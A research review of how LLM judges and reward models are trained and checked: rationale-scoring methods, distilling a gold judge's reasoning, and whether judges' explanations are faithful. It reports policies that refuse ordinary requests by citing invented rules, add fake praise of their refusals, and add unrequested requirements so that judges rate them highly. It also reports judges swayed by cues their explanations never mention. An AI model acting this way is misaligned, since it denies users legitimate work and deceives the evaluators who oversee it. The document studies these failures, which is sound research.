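This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the gold judgements or, on HelpSteer3, merged the annotators' comments and picked out the decisive difference. Gemini was told to put factual errors ahead of style, and other strong models probably have the same priorities. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't fit the pattern. With reasoning, its verdicts on HelpSteer3 were slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking's (77.5 against 76.0 per cent), yet its rationales failed the check two and a half times as often. Either its reasons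 are much worse than its verdicts, or many of them are sound reasons that Gemini didn't choose.

RationaleRM's checklists are a more independent test because they keep all the specific faults that people named. The best models Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40 per cent of these faults. This doesn't refute the reply, since R-Align requires only the decisive reason, but it suggests that strong models' reasons match Gemini's selection of human reasons much more closely than they match the full set.

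The strong models' failures also give a rough idea of the size of the problem. GPT-5-thinking fails the check on about 12 per cent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. If all the rationales that failed were sound alternatives, about one sound rationale in eight would not be rewarded under R-Align. The share could be higher for a judge less similar to Gemini.

### Three scores for a rationale

DeCert treats a rationale as a certificate, an argument that should be enough to establish the verdict. For each criterion, the judge writes an observation about each answer, names the better one or declares a tie, and explains why. The criteria have fixed weights that depend on the type of prompt. For general prompts, correctness and instruction following count for 0.30 each, completeness for 0.25 and clarity for 0.15. For code and science, correctness rises to 0.40.

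**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow. DeCert breaks the rationale into single claims and records which claims rest on which others. Claim $j$ gets a score $g_j$ between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and a score $\ell_j$ for how well it follows from the claims it rests on. Its validity is

$$q_j = \min_h \, g_h \ell_h$$

where $h$ runs over claim $j$ and every claim beneath it, so a conclusion can't be more valid than its weakest premise. The least valid claim under criterion $k$ sets that criterion's score, $s_k$. With $\omega_k$ for the weight of the criterion, the soundness of the whole rationale is

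$$S_{\text{snd}} = \prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}$$

In a judgement about code, a half-supported claim about correctness lowers soundness to 0.76, and one about clarity lowers it to 0.90. A score of 0 on any criterion makes the product 0. A criterion that the rationale never mentions scores 1, so an empty rationale would have a soundness of 1.

A language model checks the claims. It is instructed to work out for itself whether, for example, a calculation is wrong, rather than trust the answer. This is hard without a reference. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) concludes that a model scoring an answer without a reference measures plausibility rather than correctness. In the small test for RM-NLHF, gpt-5-mini assessed rationales no better than chance until it saw the human critique. In DeCert, the model checks one claim at a time, which is a narrower task and may be easier.

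**Coverage** measures whether the rationale addresses the differences that matter. An analyser, GPT-4o-mini, reads the prompt and both answers and lists up to six important issues. It doesn't see the judge's rationale or verdict. Issue $t$ has an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3, and $m_{tj}$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how well claim $j$ addresses it. As in RationaleRM, each claim can match only one issue. For the best such matching $P$,

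$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\max_P \sum_{(t,j)\in P} \rho_t\, m_{tj}\, q_j}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

Suppose the analyser lists two issues for the presentation example: the losing reply is clinical (importance 3), and the winning reply is easier to scan (importance 1). The rationale about bullet points then has a coverage of 0.25, and a rationale about empathy has 0.75. If the analyser listed only the second issue, the bullet-point rationale would have a coverage of 1 and the empathy rationale 0.

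The analyser's list is therefore also a kind of reference, and the original objection applies to it. A judge gets no coverage credit for a sound reason that GPT-4o-mini left out. On 500 examples for which people had listed the issues, GPT-4o-mini found 29 per cent of the human issues, and 32 per cent of its own issues were on the human lists. The larger GPT-4o found only 30 per cent of the human issues, though 42 per cent of its own were on the human lists. The human lists may also be incomplete, but these figures leave little doubt that coverage measures agreement with one model's selection of issues.

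**Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to establish the verdict. Let $d_k$ be the comparison on criterion $k$, from −1 if answer B is better to +1 if answer A is better. A verified finding fixes $d_k$ or narrows its range, and a criterion without one keeps the full range from −1 to 1. The verdict $v$ is +1 for A and −1 for B. DeCert assumes the values least favourable to the verdict:

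$$B = \min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k, \qquad S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1+B}{2}$$

Suppose a judge prefers answer A on a general prompt and makes these findings:

| Criterion | Weight | Finding | Range of $d_k$ | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | A is better | 1 | +0.30 |
| Instruction following | 0.30 | Tie | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.25 | Not discussed | −1 to 1 | −0.25 |
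| Clarity | 0.15 | B is better | −1 | −0.15 |

The worst-case sum is −0.10, so decision support is 0.45. The findings favour A, but B could still win if it were much more complete. If the judge also finds that A and B are equally complete, the sum rises to +0.15 and decision support to 0.58.

This formula favours judges that go through every criterion. A rationale that names only a fatal bug scores at most 0.40, although most people would consider it sufficient. The bullet-point rationale, which concerns only clarity, scores 0.15.

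The quality of the whole rationale is the geometric mean of the three scores:

$$Q = (S_{\text{snd}}\, S_{\text{cov}}\, S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}$$

With a geometric mean, a high score on one check can't make up for a zero on another.

### Planting flaws to test the scores

To test whether bad reasoning lowers the scores, Sun and colleagues added one kind of flaw at a time to 2,000 judgements. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each score fell by more than 0.05.

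| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Supporting criteria removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Each check mainly catches the flaw it was designed for, and omissions are the hardest to catch. When the edit only added a true advantage of the losing answer, the combined score still fell in 16.5 per cent of cases. When it added true but irrelevant details, the score fell in 20.5 per cent. Penalising the first kind of edit is unfortunate, since a fair comparison often mentions a real advantage of the losing answer.

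The 47.8 per cent for decision support is lower than the formula would suggest. Removing a verified finding that supports the verdict should lower the score by the criterion's full weight, which is never less than 0.10. Perhaps many of the removed findings had already failed verification, or perhaps the program ignores criteria the judge doesn't mention instead of counting them against the verdict. The note beside the list of weights, that omitted criteria don't enter the scores, can be read this second way. If the program does this, the bullet-point rationale would get a decision support of 1 instead of 0.15, and only coverage would separate it from the rationale about empathy.

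### Training on judgements with the same verdict

Sun and colleagues used these scores to build training data from about 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs:

1. GPT-4o writes three judgements of each pair and Qwen3-8B writes five.
2. Each judgement gets a total score of $(O + 0.5\,Q)/1.5$, where $O$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Correct judgements score at least 0.67 and wrong ones at most 0.33, so even the worst correct judgement ranks above the best wrong one.
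3. If the eight judgements include both correct and wrong verdicts, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring become a DPO pair.
4. If all eight verdicts are correct, the judgements with the best and worst rationales become a DPO pair, provided their values of $Q$ differ by more than 0.25.
5. If all eight are wrong, the developers discard them.

The fourth step lets the judge learn from groups that contribute nothing to outcome-only training. It supplied about 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs. Before DPO, the judge learns to imitate about 10,000 of the highest-scoring judgements.

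In one of these pairs, the user asks how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Answer A gives the correct figure, 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. Both judgements rate A higher, but one describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and favours A mainly for its presentation. This first judgement scores 0.23 on soundness, 0.50 on coverage and 1 on decision support, which gives a $Q$ of 0.49. The second identifies the wrong conversion and has a $Q$ of 0.98. DPO then makes the second judgement more likely and the first less likely.

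The presentation example would also produce a pair. None of the four criteria is about tone, so empathy is counted under instruction following. With the coverage scores above, the empathy rationale then has a $Q$ of 0.61 and the bullet-point rationale 0.33. That is just enough to pass the threshold, but it depends on the analyser having listed empathy as the main issue.

### Results against outcome-only training

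Sun and colleagues trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For comparison, they also trained outcome-only judges on data from the same source, selected by verdict alone. The RM-Bench column gives ordinary accuracy, while the JudgeBench column gives position-consistent accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
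|---|---|---|
| Llama, outcome-only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama, DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, outcome-only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen, DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 |

Both judges improved on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench's 350 comparisons, they got only 12 and 13 more answers right. On RM-Bench, both gained about 5 points in chat, where formatting often misleads a judge, but only 1 to 2 points in mathematics. The Qwen judge also scored higher than R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge on the same tests.

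The largest gains are in position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer3, which rose from 45.2 to 60.0 per cent for Llama and from 53.6 to 62.9 per cent for Qwen. Sun and colleagues attribute this robustness to answer order to rationale supervision alone, because they never trained the judges on swapped answers. But these figures compare DeCert with untrained models, so some of the improvement may come from training on correct verdicts.

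A better comparison is between outcome-only training with and without the 3,000 pairs with equal verdicts. Adding them raised the Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent. But the judge also trained on more pairs, and some may pair a GPT-4o judgement with one from the weaker Qwen3-8B, which would teach the judge to write like GPT-4o. Training on the same number of equal-verdict pairs, with the preferred judgement in each chosen at random, would show how much the scores contribute.

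The result also depends heavily on how DeCert combines the three scores. With an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, accuracy on RM-Bench was 43.0 per cent, below the outcome-only judge. The geometric mean caught planted flaws only slightly more often than the ordinary average, so the difference of almost 10 points in accuracy is hard to explain. Repeated training runs would show whether chance played a part. The threshold mattered much less, with accuracy between 51.9 and 52.9 per cent for gaps of 0.15 to 0.25.

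Sun and colleagues also tested the judge's reasons outside DeCert's own scoring system, by comparing them with RationaleRM's human checklists. They measured average precision, which RationaleRM uses as its rationale reward. The score was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the equal-verdict pairs, and 0.262 with them. The judge had never trained on human rationales, so it can't have learned to repeat what annotators wrote. However, longer rationales could account for some of the gain, because average precision doesn't penalise padding.

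### Changing the evidence

A judge could learn to write rationales that sound specific without reading the answers more carefully. To test for this, Sun and colleagues made a small edit to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs that changed an important issue. In the example about light, the edit could correct answer B's conversion. A judge that checks the answer should then stop calling the conversion wrong.

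With DeCert, the share of rationales with an updated assessment of the edited issue rose from 64.5 to 88.9 per cent for Llama and from 87.2 to 93.4 per cent for Qwen. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0 to 11.1 per cent for Llama and from 30.5 to 7.3 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's two initial figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some of its rationales must have included an updated assessment while still repeating the false claim.

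This is stronger evidence than a count of flaws in the rationales, because a judge can't pass by changing its style. The flaws also became less common. Conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5 to 3.3 per cent of reasons, but unsupported claims that an answer was more correct fell only from 35.0 to 25.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues point out that none of this shows whether the rationale reflects how the judge reached its verdict.

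They also tested only 8-billion-parameter judges and did not use them to train a policy. The more careful rationales might make a DeCert judge harder to exploit, but a policy trained with it could inherit its weaknesses, such as the fixed criteria and the reliance on GPT-4o-mini to determine what matters.

### Checking only the errors a verifier reports

A similar method has already helped to train a policy in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier that reads a proof, describes its errors and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. At first, the verifier's reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors.

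To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses to provide its training data, but nobody had to write a reference list of errors for each proof. With $s$ for the expert's score and $s'$ for the verifier's, the reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

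Suppose a verifier correctly scores a proof 0 but reports one real error and one invented error. The meta-verifier's instructions call for a grade of 0.5, which halves the reward. If every reported error is invented, the reward is 0.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these grades also supplied the reward, so the improvement partly reflects how well the verifier learned to get high grades from that meta-verifier.

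In DeCert's terms, the meta-verifier checks soundness but not coverage. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. The rest of the reward mostly makes up for this, because a verifier that misses a fatal error will usually score the proof too highly. This works for proofs, where one fatal error is enough to make the proof fail. It would not work as well for comparing two answers, because a rationale like the one about bullet points would earn the full reward for being true and leading to the right verdict.

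Shao and colleagues also found that checking reported errors is easier than finding them, as with R-Align and EnGRICH. They used this finding to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports an error. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it if the votes uphold enough of the analyses that gave that score. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

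The verifier then provided the reward for a policy that writes proofs. With extensive searching and checking, this policy solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues did not train a second policy using a verifier without the meta-verifier's supervision, so it is unclear how much that supervision contributed.

Dual RM, a method presented at ACL 2026, instead values a rationale by its effect on the quality of an answer. By this standard, telling the writer of the clinical reply that it sounds cold is more useful than recommending bullet points. But this requires a measure of answer quality, and a measure that favours bullet points would also favour the rationale that recommends them. Also, a useful criticism is not always the reason for a preference. Correcting a misspelling improves an answer even if the answer lost because of a factual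 error.

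## Copying a gold judge's reasoning and what policies learn from the copy

A developer with access to a strong judge can train a smaller judge to reproduce its full reasoning, without checking each rationale against a reference or the evidence. In an experiment published in March 2026, policies trained with such a smaller judge earned high scores even from the strong judge by learning to mislead it.

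### A judge that is right by definition

The researchers declared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model that R-Align uses as its meta-judge, to be the gold judge. This means that they treated its scores as correct by definition. In the main version of the experiment, judges score one answer at a time instead of comparing two, so the score takes the place of a verdict. The experiment has four steps:

1. The gold judge reads a request and an answer, reasons about them, and gives the answer a score from 0 to 9.
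2. Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters train on these judgements so that they can stand in for the gold judge.
3. Each stand-in provides the reward for training policies, which start from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B.
4. At several points during this training, the stand-in and the gold judge both score the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts.

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which replaced human annotators, whose labels are expensive, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels.

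When the preferences come from people, reward hacking is hard to measure, because nobody has rated the thousands of new answers that a policy writes in training. A gold judge can score all of them. Suppose a reward model is trained to copy the gold judge, and a policy is then trained against that reward model. If the reward model's average score rises from 5 to 9 while the gold judge's falls from 5 to 3, the policy has learned to raise the reward model's score in ways that don't raise the gold judge's.

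*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measurement and acknowledges that a gold judge isn't ground truth. It argues that a fixed bias in one of the judges can't make the two scores drift apart or hide it when they do. This is true if a judge gives every answer one point too many, but not if the policy can learn to exploit the bias. If a trick fools both judges, both scores rise together and the measurement doesn't detect the problem.

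### Verdict-only judges and the falling gold score

The simplest stand-ins output a score without reasons, and they learned to match the gold judge well. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with the judge from 41.7 to 87.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

All the policies trained with verdict-only judges nevertheless ended in severe reward hacking. Most of them eventually received the highest possible score, 9, from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores peaked and then dropped. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting model didn't help either. With the largest judge, the gold score fell at all four penalty strengths tested.

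*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in school mathematics, where an answer key shows whether a policy has improved. The judges saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and gave only a yes or no. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a small policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. Rewarding the policy for correct answers didn't clearly improve its accuracy either, so the lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges, but accuracy fell only with the smaller judge.

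### The difference that the gold judge's reasoning made

The researchers trained their reasoning judges in two stages. The judges first learned by distillation, imitating the gold judge's reasoning on about 164,000 examples. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's score. The reasoning and the score here come from the same judge, whereas developers who imitate filtered rationales can't be sure that a rationale gives the real reason for a label.

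The scores that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of these judges gave the policies again rose almost to the maximum, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too. The gold judge's scores increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

To test whether the imitation stage mattered, the researchers trained two more judges with reinforcement learning alone. These judges also reasoned before giving a score but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. The table compares them with the other judges, including a verdict-only judge that also read a rubric (a list of criteria) that the gold judge had written for each request.

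| Stand-in | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, verdict only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |

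When the 4-billion-parameter judge skipped the imitation stage, its agreement with the gold judge fell by less than one point, but the policies trained with it got low gold scores instead of high ones. Both 14-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge more than the 4-billion-parameter judge with the imitation stage did, yet their policies still failed. At least among judges this accurate, agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will work in training.

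One plausible explanation is that a judge that has learned how the gold judge examines answers is more likely to match its scores on the unfamiliar answers a policy writes during training.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. GPT-OSS-120B can reason at three levels of effort, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its score on AIME25 rises from 50.4 per cent at low effort to 92.5 per cent at high effort. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning from each level, keeping only examples where the gold judge gave the same score as it did at high effort. The labels were therefore equally good, and the judges differed mainly in the reasoning they had copied.

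| Effort of the copied reasoning | Average length in tokens | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner and hacked more severely. Those trained with the medium-effort judge were better, but on average worse than those trained with the high-effort judge. The judge's size also limited the benefit of copying the gold judge's reasoning, since a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had done so slowed the decline in the gold score but did not stop it.

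The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential. The evidence is strong within this experiment, but it doesn't show that the reasoning had to come from the gold judge. The imitation stage also gave the judges 164,000 worked examples of careful judging, and a different strong model might have supplied equally useful ones. Training a judge on another model's reasoning and then measuring the policy's gold score would show whether the source of the reasoning mattered.

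In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), judges that had imitated a teacher's reasoning before reinforcement learning were less biased than judges that had first learned to give verdicts without reasons. The choice of teacher also made a noticeable difference. The tests used fixed datasets and did not involve policies. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, which was not their gold judge. Its accuracy against the gold labels rose only from 60.0 to 64.7 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2 per cent. Reasoning copied from a teacher other than the gold judge may not lead to the gold judge's verdicts.

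Raychev and colleagues' main finding was that verdict-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges, which seems to contradict the March experiment. But their gold judge gave only verdicts, so their reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to copy. These judges resemble the March experiment's judges trained with reinforcement learning alone, which also failed. The two experiments still disagree about verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues followed their policies for about 460 steps, and a longer run might have shown a steeper decline.

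### Why rubrics were not enough

Giving a judge the gold judge's rubrics takes less compute than training it to reason, because the judge can still output a single number. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they added only 1.9 points, and the policies exploited the judge much as before.

The gold judge wrote each rubric from the request and the scoring rules before seeing any answer, whereas it wrote its reasoning after seeing the answer. In the presentation example, a rubric might list sympathy as a criterion, but it can't show that a particular reply only sounds sympathetic. A verdict-only judge has to detect that without writing down any steps.

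A policy can also exploit rubrics that the judge applies well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained policy. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were shown the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when they were not. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics rewards an answer for containing something, and little penalises errors.

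### How the policies earned their high gold scores

A policy's gold score can rise without the policy improving. After 1,100 steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy no longer did what users asked. It declined ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, citing a rule it had made up. It then added text that appeared to come from outside the answer and that praised the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected 100 examples by hand and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

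The gold judge gave the refusal to write the essay a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was right, and found nothing adversarial in the answer. Its instructions were to look for answers crafted to obtain a high score and rate them very poorly. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold judge still missed it.

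The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers to the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard v2, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 per cent. On the hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1 per cent. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models.

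In a smaller test, the stand-ins compared two answers. Each of the policy's answers to a prompt received its average win rate against the others in its group as the reward:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j]$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group. The number of comparisons grows with the square of $G$, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. As with single scores, the verdict-only judge led to severe reward hacking, while the gold judge rated the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly. That policy scored 86.2 per cent on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 and 90.8 on creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3 with 86.8 and 92.4.

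This policy did attempt the tasks, but it also added requirements that the user had never set and that its answer met. In one example, the user asked for a script that takes a screenshot of a video every ten seconds. GPT-4.1 mistook the added requirements for the user's, faulted the competing answer for ignoring them, and called the policy's answer exactly correct. The policy's script would fail when run because it calls a function that its video library doesn't have.

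The high scores therefore reflect misled judges more than better answers. Some of the slow improvement in the first several hundred steps may have been real. People could compare answers from before and after the sudden rise to find out how much.

Gold scores can also hide milder problems. Raychev and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the stories from one of their best-rated policies opened with the same line. Their gold judge compared stories for the same prompt, so it could not detect repetition across prompts.

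### Blind spots pass to the copy

A reward model that learns to reason like the gold judge can reject tricks that the gold judge would recognise, including the easy ones that work on a reward model trained only on verdicts. The remaining tricks are those that fool both the reward model and the gold judge. Long training then pushes the policy towards exploiting the gold judge's own weaknesses. Closer agreement with the gold judge can't prevent this, because a perfect copy would have the same weaknesses.

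GPT-OSS-120B makes mistakes on ordinary answers as well. Mahmoud and colleagues used their three stronger models to check its decisions whenever it credited their policy with meeting a new criterion. The three models unanimously rejected 15 to 21 per cent of these credits in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science. The rejection rate stayed roughly level during training, but with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it climbed from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine.

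*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced how a judge's blind spot reaches a policy. Yue and Vance trained models to answer short factual questions or say that they didn't know. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of these answers. After training, Llama was tested on questions it hadn't trained on and refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it had known. Yue and Vance then switched to a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. Llama refused to name 5 per cent of the capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90 per cent when it rejected them.

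Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, causing the two models tested to lose 85 and 95 per cent of these capitals. The judges came from different developers but had the same blind spot. Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in longer, open-ended answers. The success of the March policies against GPT-4.1 suggests that judges share some weaknesses there too.

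These results also affect how far Arena-Hard scores can be trusted as evidence for the other methods. Policies were trained with the RM-NLHF, RationaleRM and EnGRICH judges for only 90 to 100 steps, while the sudden rise in the March experiment began after at least 700. Steps differ in size between experiments, but those policies probably had less opportunity to discover such tricks, and their results don't show what longer training would do. On the mathematics and coding tests that Lai and colleagues used, a policy that refuses every request would score close to zero, however highly a judge scored its refusals.

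## Whether the stated reason produces the verdict

A policy learns only from a judge's verdicts, so better rationales protect it only if those verdicts depend on the reasons the judge writes. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led the judge to its verdict. A rationale can agree with a reference and be true of the two answers without being faithful.

Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A is a full paragraph and gives 1989, while answer B is one line and gives 1991. A judge picks A and writes that B has the wrong year. This is true and matches the reference rationale, so R-Align would give the full reward. But suppose this judge always picks the longer answer, so the wrong year did not affect its verdict. If someone pads B to twice A's length without correcting the year, the judge picks B and praises its detail.

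A judge's internal activations can contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open judges on adversarial items from the LLMBar benchmark, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time. A small classifier trained to predict those labels from the judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent, or 68.6 per cent after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. They warn that finding such information inside a judge doesn't show that the judge used it.

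Rationale rewards measure whether a rationale agrees with a reference or, in DeCert's case, mainly whether it is true. Even DeCert's edited answers test only whether the rationale follows the evidence. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change something and see whether the verdict changes too.

### Changing the labels and leaving the texts alone

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed the labels attached to summaries. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, both were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither should have won. Of 100 sampled pairs, one annotator called 94 a tie and the other called 92 a tie.

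One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. The judges saw each pair of summaries without labels, with the language-model label on the first summary, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. In the last condition, they gave a verdict under the swapped labels and then learned the correct ones.

For the verdicts, the main measure is the share of all movement, relative to the condition without labels, that goes towards the summary the label favours:

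$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

$F$ is the increase in verdicts for the favoured summary, $O$ the increase for the other summary, and $T$ the increase in ties. Tapwal and colleagues analysed the explanations only for pairs whose verdict stayed the same. They measured how far the explanation's embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) moved, and whether it was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label.

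Without labels, the judges chose the first summary 46 to 55 per cent of the time. They chose it 75 to 100 per cent of the time when it had the language-model label, and the range was the same when the labels were swapped. A judge anchored on the label would have moved to the second summary after the swap. Adding labels therefore changed the verdicts, but it hardly mattered which summary had which label.

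After the correction in the final condition, the judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts. This doesn't fit well with the other results, because Mistral-7B changed 76 per cent of its verdicts even though it always chose the first summary, including when the labels were swapped. The invitation to reconsider may have mattered more than the labels.

The results for the explanations are also hard to interpret. The paper reports that explanations moved by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the verdict stayed the same. By the paper's formula, two explanations of the same pair would then be almost opposite in meaning, so the figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, which the paper also defines. In a second measure, an explanation scores 1 if it is closer to the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to the other. The average was 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25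 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the others, so most explanations were closer to the other label. The experiment shows that irrelevant labels can change explanations, but it is weak evidence that the explanations turn into arguments for the favoured label.

Tapwal and colleagues tested two remedies. The first tells the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without naming a winner. The notes are then locked, and the judge must score both summaries from the notes alone and add up the scores.

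The table gives the range over the five judges in per cent. For the last two rows, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident.

| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, without labels | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Verdicts changed after the correction | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55 | 48–70 | 15–26 |
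| Explanations that echo the confident tone | 48–67 | 50–70 | 18–26 |

Listing criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding and tone than asking for a direct verdict did. A criterion such as completeness may let the judge justify a preference for length. Proof-Before-Preference did best throughout, partly because it declares a tie on most pairs. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, so the results don't show how well the method resists labels when one summary is better. The notes can also be slanted before they are locked.

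Tapwal and colleagues tested only summarisation and did not report confidence intervals or repeated runs. They also say that stability under changed labels is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Cues that move the verdict and go unmentioned

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told six model judges that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned dates either. These models are now old, and each test used only 100 pairs, but shifts this large are well beyond chance.

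Qwen3-235B was an exception. On factual questions, 57 per cent of its explanations mentioned the date, but its verdicts shifted by 32 points. Although its explanations were more faithful than GPT-4o's, its verdicts were no better.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in judges that listen to speech. The study changed one property of a recording at a time and asked five judges which of two clips had the better quality. When one clip was 6 decibels louder and otherwise identical, the judges preferred it 57.8 per cent of the time on average, counting ties as half. They preferred more richly worded speech with the same meaning 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.7 per cent for human listeners.

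The rationales rarely named these properties. For loudness, Huo and colleagues examined the rationales of one judge, UniSRM. All of them used general terms such as "prosody" or "naturalness", but none contained words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned amplitude, decibels or level. For the richer wording, at most 3 per cent of the rationales they examined mentioned length. When a clip played the same speech twice, the rationales mentioned it more often, in 6 to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the judge.

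UniSRM preferred the louder clip 57.5 per cent of the time, so loudness probably decided only a minority of its comparisons. The rationales for the others did not need to mention it, but one would still expect more mentions than almost none. Huo and colleagues add that their word search covers only what the judge wrote. A judge may represent loudness internally without naming it, and a word like "prosody" can refer to several properties of sound.

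### When a missing cue is only an omission

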